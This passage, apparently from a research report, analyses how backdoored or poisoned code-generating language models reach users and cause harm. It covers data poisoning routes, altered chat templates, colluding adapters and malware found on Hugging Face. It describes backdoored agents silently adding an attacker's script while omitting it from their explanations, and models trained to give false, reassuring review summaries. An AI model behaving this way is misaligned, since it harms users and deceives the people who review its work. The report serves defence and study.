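It is less clear whether asking for secure code would work with a backdoored assistant, because the attacker trained the model that receives the request. In Oh and colleagues' study, one security expert got safer code by repeatedly asking the poisoned tool for it. An attacker could try to prevent this by including requests for secure code among the poisoned examples.

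### How often people check generated code

Laboratory studies are small and artificial, but surveys can indicate how often developers check AI-written code in their normal work. The software company Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its *2026 State of Code Developer Survey*. The developers estimated that AI wrote 42% of the code they committed (saved to a project's official record). Although 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% said they always check it before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from a finding that developers check too little.

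Academic researchers found a similar figure among users of coding agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of these users in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 52% carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Only 38% used automated tests or similar checks in their reviews, and 21% had another developer look at the code.

People in specialised fields report different ways of checking AI-generated code. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) draws on a survey in which 621 people described how they check such code. Of these, 79% reviewed it manually, 60% used automated tests or checks, and 5% did not check it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) studied people who program for scientific research. When they described their checks in their own words, 52.8% mentioned running the code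 to see whether it worked, 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 2.8% mentioned a set of tests.

Some of the gap between 79% and 19.4% must come from differences in the questions. The first survey asked people how they verify code, and "manual review" can mean anything from a quick look to a careful reading. The scientists had to name their checks unprompted, so some who read the code may not have mentioned it. Their most common check is also the least useful against a backdoor, because a well-made payload leaves the program working.

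In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that reading every line could not keep pace with the amount of code agents produce. None of these percentages measures a reviewer's chance of finding a flaw. The respondents also may not be typical. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and rejected 251 because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast. They rejected another because a written answer began "A strong survey response would be:", apparently pasted from a chatbot.

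Records of public projects avoid the problem of self-reporting. Developers usually propose changes to these projects as pull requests, which others can discuss before accepting. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), several researchers have found that many pull requests from agents receive no human review. When people do review AI-written code, they tend to go through more rounds of comments than for human-written code.

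In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Accounts that run fleets of automated agents received far fewer comments than other accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure of review, since a reviewer who reads the code carefully and finds nothing wrong may not write any.

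Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher described having to ask one AI model to read what another had produced.

A reviewing agent could catch a payload that a busy person would miss, but if it uses the same backdoored model, the attacker may have trained that model to approve the flaw. The false, reassuring summaries in Wang and colleagues' experiments show that a model can learn this kind of behavior. Using an unrelated model for review would make the attack harder, but only 12% of the agent users in Wu and colleagues' survey used another AI tool to review code.

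### When a coding agent acts

Besides writing code, a coding agent may read private files, install software or contact other computers. Wu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow surveys in which the share of developers who use agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

For a backdoor that produces a harmful command, the steps to actual damage are:

1. The agent sends the model the user's request and some of the project's files, and this input contains the trigger.
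2. The model answers with an instruction to take a particular action.
3. The agent's software checks its settings. It may carry out the instruction immediately, refuse it or ask the user.
4. If the software asks, the user approves or rejects the action.
5. The command runs, with access to whatever files and networks the software allows.

The damage can occur without anyone copying the code or releasing a finished program. The third and fourth steps replace the decisions that a programmer makes when reading a suggestion. *MetaBackdoor*'s email experiment reached only the second step, so the software's settings or the user could still have stopped the attack.

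In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved requests for at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The share was highest for access to the internet or connected services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

Among participants who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training developers to read code thoroughly may therefore still leave a company exposed to payloads that act through commands, whose effects may never appear in the code.

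Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also get tired of approving requests. Developers who work on systems where a failure could injure people also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

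Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines of code that have changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. The survey can't show that reading diffs caused the difference, and these developers may simply be more careful.

Which step can stop an attack depends on the payload:

| Payload | Does a request for permission reveal it? | Step that can stop it |
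|---|---|---|
| A security flaw in ordinary code | Rarely, because the user asked for the file to change | Reading or scanning the code |
| A destructive command | Yes, if the user reads the command | Approval before commands run |
| Reading passwords or keys | Yes, if the agent asks before opening those files | Keeping the files out of the agent's reach |
| Sending data to an attacker | Only if the destination looks wrong to the user | Blocking unknown network addresses |

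Limits on an agent's access to files and networks don't depend on a person's attention, so they still work when someone approves every action, but not everyone sets them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of respondents restricted their agents' access and 63% required an approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 20% kept or examined a log of what their agents did, so the rest would struggle to work out later how an attack had happened.

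A backdoor that keeps making requests puts more strain on the approval step. Suppose a user examines each request closely 90% of the time, always recognises a harmful one when looking closely, and approves the rest unread. A single harmful request succeeds 10% of the time. If the agent makes five such requests during a task, and the user rejects each one they recognise but lets the agent continue, the chance that at least one succeeds is

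1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If the user instead stops the agent at the first harmful request they recognise, the attack works only when the first request goes through unread, so its chance of success remains 10%. A rejected command should therefore lead to an investigation. But agents often propose clumsy or unnecessary commands for innocent reasons, so a user who rejects one may have no reason to suspect the model.

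### Multiplying the steps

For a payload that consists of vulnerable code, the steps from request to harm form a chain:

The share of requests that put a flaw into use equals the share of requests with the trigger multiplied by the attack success rate, the share of flawed code that is kept, and the share of kept code that reaches use.

The "share kept" is how often a developer leaves the payload in the code, and the "share reaching use" is how much of the kept code passes later reviews and tests and runs in a real system. For an agent's command, the last two factors combine into the share of commands that the software or the user allows.

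The table shows this calculation for a command injection flaw. The attack success rates are for Tran and colleagues' code-style backdoor on random real scripts, relevant real scripts and generated scripts. The share kept is based on the seven out of ten developers in Oh and colleagues' generation group and the uncertainty around that figure. The other two rows are assumptions.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
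|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with the trigger (assumed) | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| Attack success rate | 31% | 81% | 93% |
| Share kept | 35% | 70% | 93% |
| Share reaching use (assumed) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Flaws in use per 10,000 requests | 0.1 | 57 | 1,557 |

In the middle case, 200 of 10,000 requests contain the trigger. The model produces 162 payloads, developers keep about 113 of them, and about 57 end up in use. The high result is more than 14,000 times the low one, although every value in the table is plausible for some attack.

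Better measurements of each step would narrow this range, but multiplying them still wouldn't give a valid estimate, because the figures come from different models, tasks and people, and changing one step can change the next. For example, if an attacker makes a flaw subtler so that developers keep it, the model may produce it less reliably. The trigger also affects which users receive the flawed code. Projects that enforce a formatting style may review code more strictly than average, while someone who types "I cannot write code" is unlikely to review it at all.

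Averages can mislead even within a single group of users. Suppose half of the developers are careful, keep 10% of payloads and let 10% of those reach use. The other half are careless, and both of their figures are 90%. The average is 50% at each step, which suggests that 25% of payloads reach use. The true figure is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 41%.

The chain also includes flaws that would have occurred anyway. In the database task, 90% of the developers kept the poisoned suggestion, but 90% of those without a tool introduced the same kind of flaw themselves. To measure the harm that a backdoor adds, researchers would need to give a backdoored model and a clean one the same kinds of requests and follow the results from prompt to finished product.

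For an attacker with a single target, the average number of flaws matters less than the chance of getting at least one into use. If the target makes 1,000 independent requests, that chance is over 99% in the middle case and about 1% in the low case. But a company's requests aren't independent, because the same reviewers and scanners check the code each time, so a scanner may block every copy of the flaw or miss them all.

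## Feasibility studies: how tampered data or models reach a victim

Generated code can carry an attacker's payload only if the victim already has a backdoored model. To get such a model to the victim, an attacker can poison the data that someone else trains on, or publish a finished model and hope that people choose it.

### Contributing data to someone else's training set

An outsider can't make a developer collect poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who pays for fake stars and followers so that dataset builders notice a poisoned code repository, but the builders can still leave it out. The attacker also doesn't know what the poisoning rate will be, because it depends on how many of the poisoned examples the developer keeps and how much other data the dataset contains.

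Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

Chance of inclusion = chance that a page takes comments × chance that the comment survives text extraction × chance that the page survives filtering

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training sets. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in saved pages with poisoned ones, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through software that dataset builders use. Filters for format, language and quality removed most of the pages. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often (7.2%), so the poison had little effect on whether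 a page was removed.

At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comment section, and an attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 attempts. However, the 3.4% counts every page with a comment system, including those on sites that require an account, hold comments for approval or delete spam before a crawler arrives, so the real chance of inclusion is lower by an unknown amount.

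Graf and colleagues chose 250 because that many documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments might not be enough. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed unnatural poison, such as text meant to make a model produce gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims written as ordinary sentences.

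The researchers also trained small models on poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival and contained no hidden trigger. Later fine-tuning on clean data weakened the preference, especially in the larger ones. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

Attempts to put text on other people's pages through adverts failed completely because the text that crawlers extract doesn't include advert content.

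This route exposes everyone who uses a model trained on the poisoned text, and the attacker can't choose who they are. The developer has to find the poison by inspecting or filtering the content, because the data arrives exactly as it was on the page and a check for alterations would find nothing.

### Changing data after a publisher has listed it

An attacker is more likely to succeed with a page that is already part of a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to exploit such pages in popular datasets.

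Many large image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, because the publishers couldn't store the images or lacked the right to distribute them. Each user downloaded the images, sometimes years later. If a website's owner had let its domain name expire by then, anyone could buy the name and put different images at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

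"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" studied ten datasets and found that an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in any one of them for no more than $60 a year at 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed. Even new datasets were vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

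The attacker can't know who will download the list afterwards. To measure how many downloads an attacker could reach, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without returning any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 that they could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. The attacker in this test could change only the images and had to use the existing captions.

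The researchers also checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this. They found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a reseller showing adverts.

The other method is to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots, which are complete copies of its articles, and developers train on these instead of the live site. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. The copying program went through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time the edit.

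Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits and corrections to estimate that such edits would have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, and for 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages, depending on the language. They made no edits themselves and expected Wikipedia's limits on suspicious accounts to reduce these shares in practice. Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training set. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public dataset.

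Wikipedia could make this attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by delaying each snapshot's release so that it can include later corrections. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out.

### What a hash can and can't stop

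Hashes are the simplest defence against substituted images. The publisher computes a hash of each image when making the list. The user's software computes the hash again after downloading and discards any image that doesn't match. With a modern cryptographic hash, an attacker who buys the domain has no practical way to make a different image that passes this check.

Harmless changes also alter an image's hash, and websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who checked every hash would have discarded 62% of the available images, though very few or none of them may have been malicious. A "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes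 the check.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets began to provide cryptographic hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the most popular download tool. But three datasets released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes. Two older face datasets had hashes, but most of the scripts for downloading them did not check the hashes.

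Hashes work better for a dataset that comes as a file, since nobody has an innocent reason to alter a fixed release. In both cases, a hash check can detect only changes made after the publisher recorded the hash, so it misses poison that was already there.

### A model that poisons its owner's data

Wu and Sang proposed a way for an outsider to turn a low poisoning rate into a high one. A developer unknowingly fine-tunes a model on a few poisoned examples. When the trigger appears, the model adds a script to the program it writes. If the developer runs the program, the script finds the training data on the developer's computer and poisons much more of it. The next model trained on that data would learn the backdoor thoroughly.

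They tested the first part of this chain with the same five models and training set as in their other experiments:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned examples | Models that produced the payload | Share of triggered trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 2 | None | 0% |
| 0.1% | About 18 | None | 0% |
| 0.3% | About 54 | DeepSeek | 4.33% |
| 0.5% | About 90 | DeepSeek, Code Llama | 37.68%, 29.63% |
| 1% | About 180 | DeepSeek, Code Llama, StarCoder2 15B, StarCoder2 7B | 57.74%, 46.22%, 6.71%, 3.66% |

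Wu and Sang write that they ran each model 1,000 times with the trigger, but their reported rate of 4.33% would then equal 43.3 trials, which isn't a whole number. They may have averaged several runs or used a different number of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

They measured only whether the script appeared in the model's output. They report no test in which the script ran and altered a dataset, and they never trained the second model. Their conclusion that about 50 examples can "entirely pollute a user's local data" is therefore a prediction. The final step, in which the second model learns from the altered data, is plausible given how well their models learned from heavily poisoned data. For the steps in between, which are untested, the generated program would need permission to change the data, and the developer would have to train again without noticing.

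A low success rate gives little protection here because the script has to run only once. At 4.33% per request, the chance that it appears at least once passes 50% after 16 triggered requests. But Wu and Sang's default trigger was "I cannot write code", which someone who builds datasets and fine-tunes models has little reason to type, so the attack would need a trigger that such a person uses.

The developer can stop this attack by running generated code where it can't reach the training data. Checking the dataset's hash before each round of training would also reveal the tampering, with few false alarms, because a private dataset shouldn't change unless its owner changes it.

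### Republished models and adapters

The attacker in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) backdoors a well-known model by altering its weights, then offers it under the original name on a genuine-looking website to attract users. Users can avoid this copy by downloading from the developer's own account or by comparing the file's hash with the developer's.

Users can't verify a volunteer's GGUF file by comparing its hash with that of the developer's original, because quantization changes the weights and the hashes never match. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) makes the same point about any change to the weights. Users can either trust the volunteer or convert the original weights themselves.

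Users can't compare a new adapter with a trusted original. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge one into a model after only a quick check. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes methods that add a backdoor to an existing adapter while preserving its ordinary skills, so an attacker doesn't need to make a useful adapter. One of these methods, CBA, doesn't need the adapter's original training data. Its developers reported high attack success rates and relatively few false triggers on six public adapters.

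The attacker still can't control which other adapters the user adds or whether the user fine-tunes the model again. Either could weaken the backdoor.

### Chat templates

Fogel and colleagues tested their chat-template attack on 18 models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, from seven families. When a user's question included "please answer precisely", the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

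On 500 factual questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The phrase or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The template checks for an exact phrase, so similar wording doesn't activate it, though it may activate a trained backdoor. Without the phrase, the model receives the same text as with the original template.

Once the attack is triggered, its success depends on whether the model follows the hidden instruction. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3 with 4 billion answered 68% correctly. Fogel and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were usually more vulnerable.

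The researchers repeated the tests for three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. The results differed by less than 5% on average, because each engine runs the template before the model receives the input.

Fogel and colleagues tested a coding agent with the trigger phrase "make it production ready". The agent built the requested web application but also added a line that loaded the attacker's script in every visitor's browser. It didn't mention the line in its explanation. The researchers ran five trials with the phrase and five without, and found nothing unusual in the code produced without it.

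On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% and 69% of triggered cases for two models, but in only 19% for the third. The third model often failed to follow it because it ran out of space while reasoning or kept working on the user's task. The benchmark's defence, which marks text from outside sources as untrusted, made no measurable difference because the instruction came from the template.

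Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, whose scanners look for malware and unsafe code. They published one file's completed scan, which showed no warnings, and later removed all the files. In June 2025, Hugging Face decided that the behaviour wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

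A user can detect this attack by comparing the template with the developer's version, and remove it by switching to that version. The attack doesn't change the weights, so nothing harmful remains after the switch. Comparison is harder for a hosting site because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. Fogel and colleagues suggest scanning for suspicious combinations of commands, but acknowledge that attackers could disguise them. They counted only 3,130 distinct templates among all the GGUF files on Hugging Face, which is few enough for a site to review each one and then check new ones as they appear.

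### Code that comes with the model

Some models load only if the user runs code that comes with them, and an attacker who controls that code can do more than change the input. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* reports that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face required such code. It also cites a survey of five model-sharing platforms that found more than 45,000 repositories with custom code. Many users thought the setting that permits this code only gave access to a model's description.

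The attack in *Secret Stealing Attacks* works even if the training computer is disconnected from the internet, because the attacker extracts passwords and other secrets later from the finished model's answers. The attacker can't see the fine-tuning data or control the training program. People who fine-tune on confidential data and then offer the model to outsiders are the most exposed.

A user can avoid the problem by choosing a model that loads in standard software without custom code. Otherwise, someone has to review the code, and the user has to keep using the reviewed version.

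### Parts that are harmful only together

Reviewing files individually can miss an attack that depends on combining them. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, trained pairs of adapters for three open-weight models. One adapter improved writing in the style of Shakespeare, and the other improved mathematics. The models refused every harmful request in one test set with either adapter alone. With both, they answered 98% to 100% of the requests according to one automatic judge, and 80% to 91% according to another. Combining either adapter with an unrelated one didn't have this effect.

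Combining the adapters acts as the trigger, so the user's prompt can be ordinary. A site with 10,000 adapters would have to test about 50 million pairs to find every attack of this kind, but a user only has to test the combination they plan to use. An ordinary safety test of the merged model would have found Ding's attack. The attacker also has to persuade someone to install both adapters, perhaps by recommending them as a set.

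In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) did something similar with two text files that accompany a model. One was a wrapper script that prepares the model's input and processes its answer, and the other contained settings. The wrapper altered the model's answer only when both files matched and the program had a secret key. In the tests, the changes were harmless, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer.

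The attack worked with 15 open and closed models, but this isn't strong evidence of generality. The wrapper changes the answer after the model has written it, so the choice of model hardly matters. The key is a bigger obstacle for an attacker, because the published files don't contain it and somebody has to supply it on the victim's system when the program runs. A person who can do that already has more access than a publisher normally would.

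Arif and colleagues also tested partial signing, in which the publisher signs the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and settings. The altered answers still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases for five models, compared with 91% to 100% without any defence. The attack never touches the signed files, so something else in the tests probably caused the drop. Signing every file would block the attack if the altered copy came from someone other than the original publisher.

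### Signatures, pinned versions and provenance records

A digital signature links a file's hash to a secret key that only the publisher should have, so anyone can check that the key's holder signed this exact file. This improves on a bare hash, which an attacker could replace along with the file if both were on the same website. Fogel and colleagues note that GGUF files circulate without signatures, so a user can't check who last changed one.

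Pinning means telling software to fetch one exact version of a model instead of the latest. It protects a user if an attacker later takes over the publisher's account or the publisher turns malicious. But it keeps any backdoor already in that version in place, and can delay a repair.

A provenance record describes how a model was made, including its base model, training data and later changes. *Model-as-a-Trojan* calls for signed weights, training processes that outsiders can verify, and reputation scores for both adapters and base models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses proof of training, which is evidence that a particular training process produced the published weights. Such evidence would make it harder for a publisher to hide an extra round of training on poisoned data.

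None of these checks shows that a model is safe. An attacker can put a valid signature on their own model. An honest developer may also train on poisoned data without knowing it, describe the process accurately and sign a model that has a backdoor. Even access to the complete training data helps only if someone can recognise the poisoned examples.

When the record of a model's history is missing, investigators can sometimes recover part of that history from the weights. *Training Leaves Traces* tests whether one model descends from another, even after fine-tuning, when their hashes no longer match. But a model's ancestry is weak evidence of how it behaves, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that attribution "is not a certificate of benign behavior".

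Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base has a similar limit. *SilentCall* (2026) found that poisoned models had moved further from their base than models trained in the same way without the poisoned data, but a hosting site would rarely have such an unpoisoned model for comparison.

Records of which models were derived from which are most useful once someone has found a backdoor. Two Granite fine-tunes have 128 descendants between them. If one of the two turned out to be poisoned, these records would show which other models to check and whose users to warn.

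### Routes and checks

The table lists the main check for each route. If the attacker is the original publisher, a signature identifies the source but doesn't stop the attack.

| Route | Attacker must control | Uncertain to the attacker | Who is exposed | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed data | Text or code on public sites | Whether developers collect it, and the poisoning rate | Users of any model trained on it | Inspecting and filtering the data |
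| Expired web address | A domain in a published list | Who downloads the list later | Developers who download from the list, and their users | A hash for each item |
| Edit before a snapshot | A public article for a short time | Whether the edit lasts until the copy | Developers who use the snapshot, and their users | Random copying order, or a delay for corrections |
| Script that alters local data | A few examples in the first training set | Whether the script appears, runs and finds the data | Developers who run generated code near their training data | Isolating generated code, and hashing the dataset |
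| Altered model under a known name | A copy and a convincing page | Whether people choose it | People who download the copy | The original developer's hash or signature |
| Backdoored adapter | The adapter's weights | Who uses it, and with what other changes | People who attach it | Behaviour tests, which may miss the trigger |
| Colluding adapters | Both adapters | Whether anyone combines them | People who merge them | Testing the merged model |
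| Altered chat template | The template in a converted file | Who downloads it, and whether the model obeys | People who run the file, and users of what they build | Comparing or replacing the template |
| Malicious model code | Code needed to load the model | Whether the victim fine-tunes the model and lets outsiders query it | People whose secrets are in the fine-tuning data | Reviewing the code and pinning that version |
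| Matching wrapper and settings | Both files, and a key on the victim's system | Whether the key is present | Users of the application | The original publisher's signature on every file |

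## Observed cases: what has been found in published models

Attackers already use several of these delivery routes on Hugging Face. In the cases security researchers have reported, the harmful part was usually ordinary malware in the model's files, and in a few it was an altered chat template. Harmful behaviour in the weights is harder to classify because investigators also have to establish whether anyone put it there on purpose.

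### Malware in the files

In 2024 the software security company JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face that could harm the computers of people who loaded them. According to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*, most looked like harmless demonstrations, and JFrog judged ten to be malicious. They used pickle, an older file format that can run code when someone loads a model.

A second company, ReversingLabs, found two more such models in early 2025. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that they had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, although Hugging Face scans for this kind of code. Loading either model gave a stranger remote control of the computer. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method, but JFrog's researchers pointed out that people who upload such tests usually choose a harmless payload. Investigators may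 therefore be unable to tell an attack from an experiment even when they have the complete code.

Several attackers in 2026 distributed malware without including a working model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository, found in March, that was presented as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 but contained only a small file that gave an attacker remote control. It had 108 downloads in three days. None of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it, though some hadn't finished scanning.

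A much more visible case followed in May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to start the model by running a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems, it failed silently.

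The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script two weeks earlier. Most of these used the names of well-known models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

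In October 2026, Pluto Security, another security company, reported imitation Qwen2 models that offer better evidence of real victims. Antipov (2026) summarises the findings in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. An attacker used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories, most posing as small test versions of Qwen2, to target people who run servers with graphics cards. If a server's owner allowed the model to run its own code, the malware started before the model loaded. It used the server to mine cryptocurrency, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

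These repositories had more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular, with 28,412, contained no real model. Hugging Face's scanners again missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the malicious code was ordinary Python. After Hugging Face removed the first group, the attacker uploaded 19 more repositories within days.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The attack therefore reached real servers, but most downloads probably did not lead to a captured server, since $5,000 is only about 16 cents per download.

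In the most recent case, attackers used models only to attract visitors. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found 3,501 demonstration pages and at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty, and that attackers had created most of them in late November 2026. The pages sent people who were looking for Roblox cheats to an outside website with instructions to paste a command into Windows.

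### The Malspark scan

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün, who publishes on the security site Malspark, found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the five. Both were "uncensored" models, altered to answer questions the originals refuse. Each file also contained a Windows program after the weights, in a section that model-loading software doesn't read. According to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, Mir2k uploaded the models on 14 and 16 November and altered both chat templates on 26 November.

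From then on, the template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program, which can steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

The files contained the program from the beginning and only their templates were initially harmless, although 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the files were completely clean at first. The difference matters to anyone who approves a model once and then accepts updates automatically. Someone who read a Mir2k template on 20 November would have found nothing wrong with it. If they had pinned that version, the hidden program would have stayed on their disk, but nothing would have prompted them to start it.

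The second account, timdedid, uploaded three models to target coding agents. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Nobody has established what the script did.

The timdedid models had a trigger and a payload, so they were backdoored in the same sense as the models in Fogel and colleagues' experiments. The trigger was in the template, though, and Düzgün's method can't show whether the attacker also changed the weights. Mir2k's templates had no trigger. The command appeared in every answer, so anyone who used either model after the change would have seen it at once, which makes this kind of attack much easier to report than a conditional one.

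*Canary* reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, a much higher rate than Düzgün found. Its count includes any template that secretly changes what a model writes, even if it only suppresses content, whereas all five models Düzgün found were meant to get malware onto a computer. Düzgün also counted only models that were still online, which excluded any that Hugging Face had already removed.

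### Downloads and victims

Düzgün put "2400+ Victims" in the title but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times, and automated systems and security researchers download models too. An attacker can also inflate the count to make a repository look trustworthy, as the fake Privacy Filter shows.

Most people who downloaded one of the five models would have had to do something else before it harmed them. A Mir2k user had to run the command on a Windows computer. Those who downloaded the file before 26 November and never updated it didn't receive the command. A timdedid user had to type the trigger phrase to an agent that could run commands. The agent also had to obey, and the models in Fogel and colleagues' tests didn't always do so.

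Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November. By then, according to 黃, they had 2,807 downloads. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

Download counts can also understate the harm, since a company that downloads a model once may put it into a product with thousands of users. This would matter most for a backdoor that inserts security holes into code, because a single download could lead to flaws in software used by people who have never heard of the model.

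### What a file scan can't see

Düzgün also released a free tool that checks a GGUF file for hidden data and suspicious templates without running the model. An investigator can recognise both directly. A Windows program doesn't belong in a model file, and, as Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* points out, anyone who reads an altered template can find the added condition.

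A backdoor in a model's weights leaves no readable instructions to find. The poisoned model has the same number of weights as a clean one, in the same arrangement, and no single weight means "insert a flaw". The file is also valid, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights.

The tool's repair function rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden data and suspicious template. It leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain in the cleaned copy.

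Düzgün found five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories, or about one in 650,000. This rate covers only two kinds of file tampering found on one day, so it can't be used to estimate how many models have a learned backdoor.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

The best-known report of suspicious behaviour in a published model's weights concerns DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

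The security company wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. It then added phrases to the model's general instructions that had nothing to do with the task, for example that the code was for a financial institution or for an organisation based in Taiwan. There were 121 versions of the instructions, and CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each version:

50 tasks × 121 versions × 5 runs = 30,250 answers per model.

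CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's website or app can't explain the results. A second language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the instructions had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when they described an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

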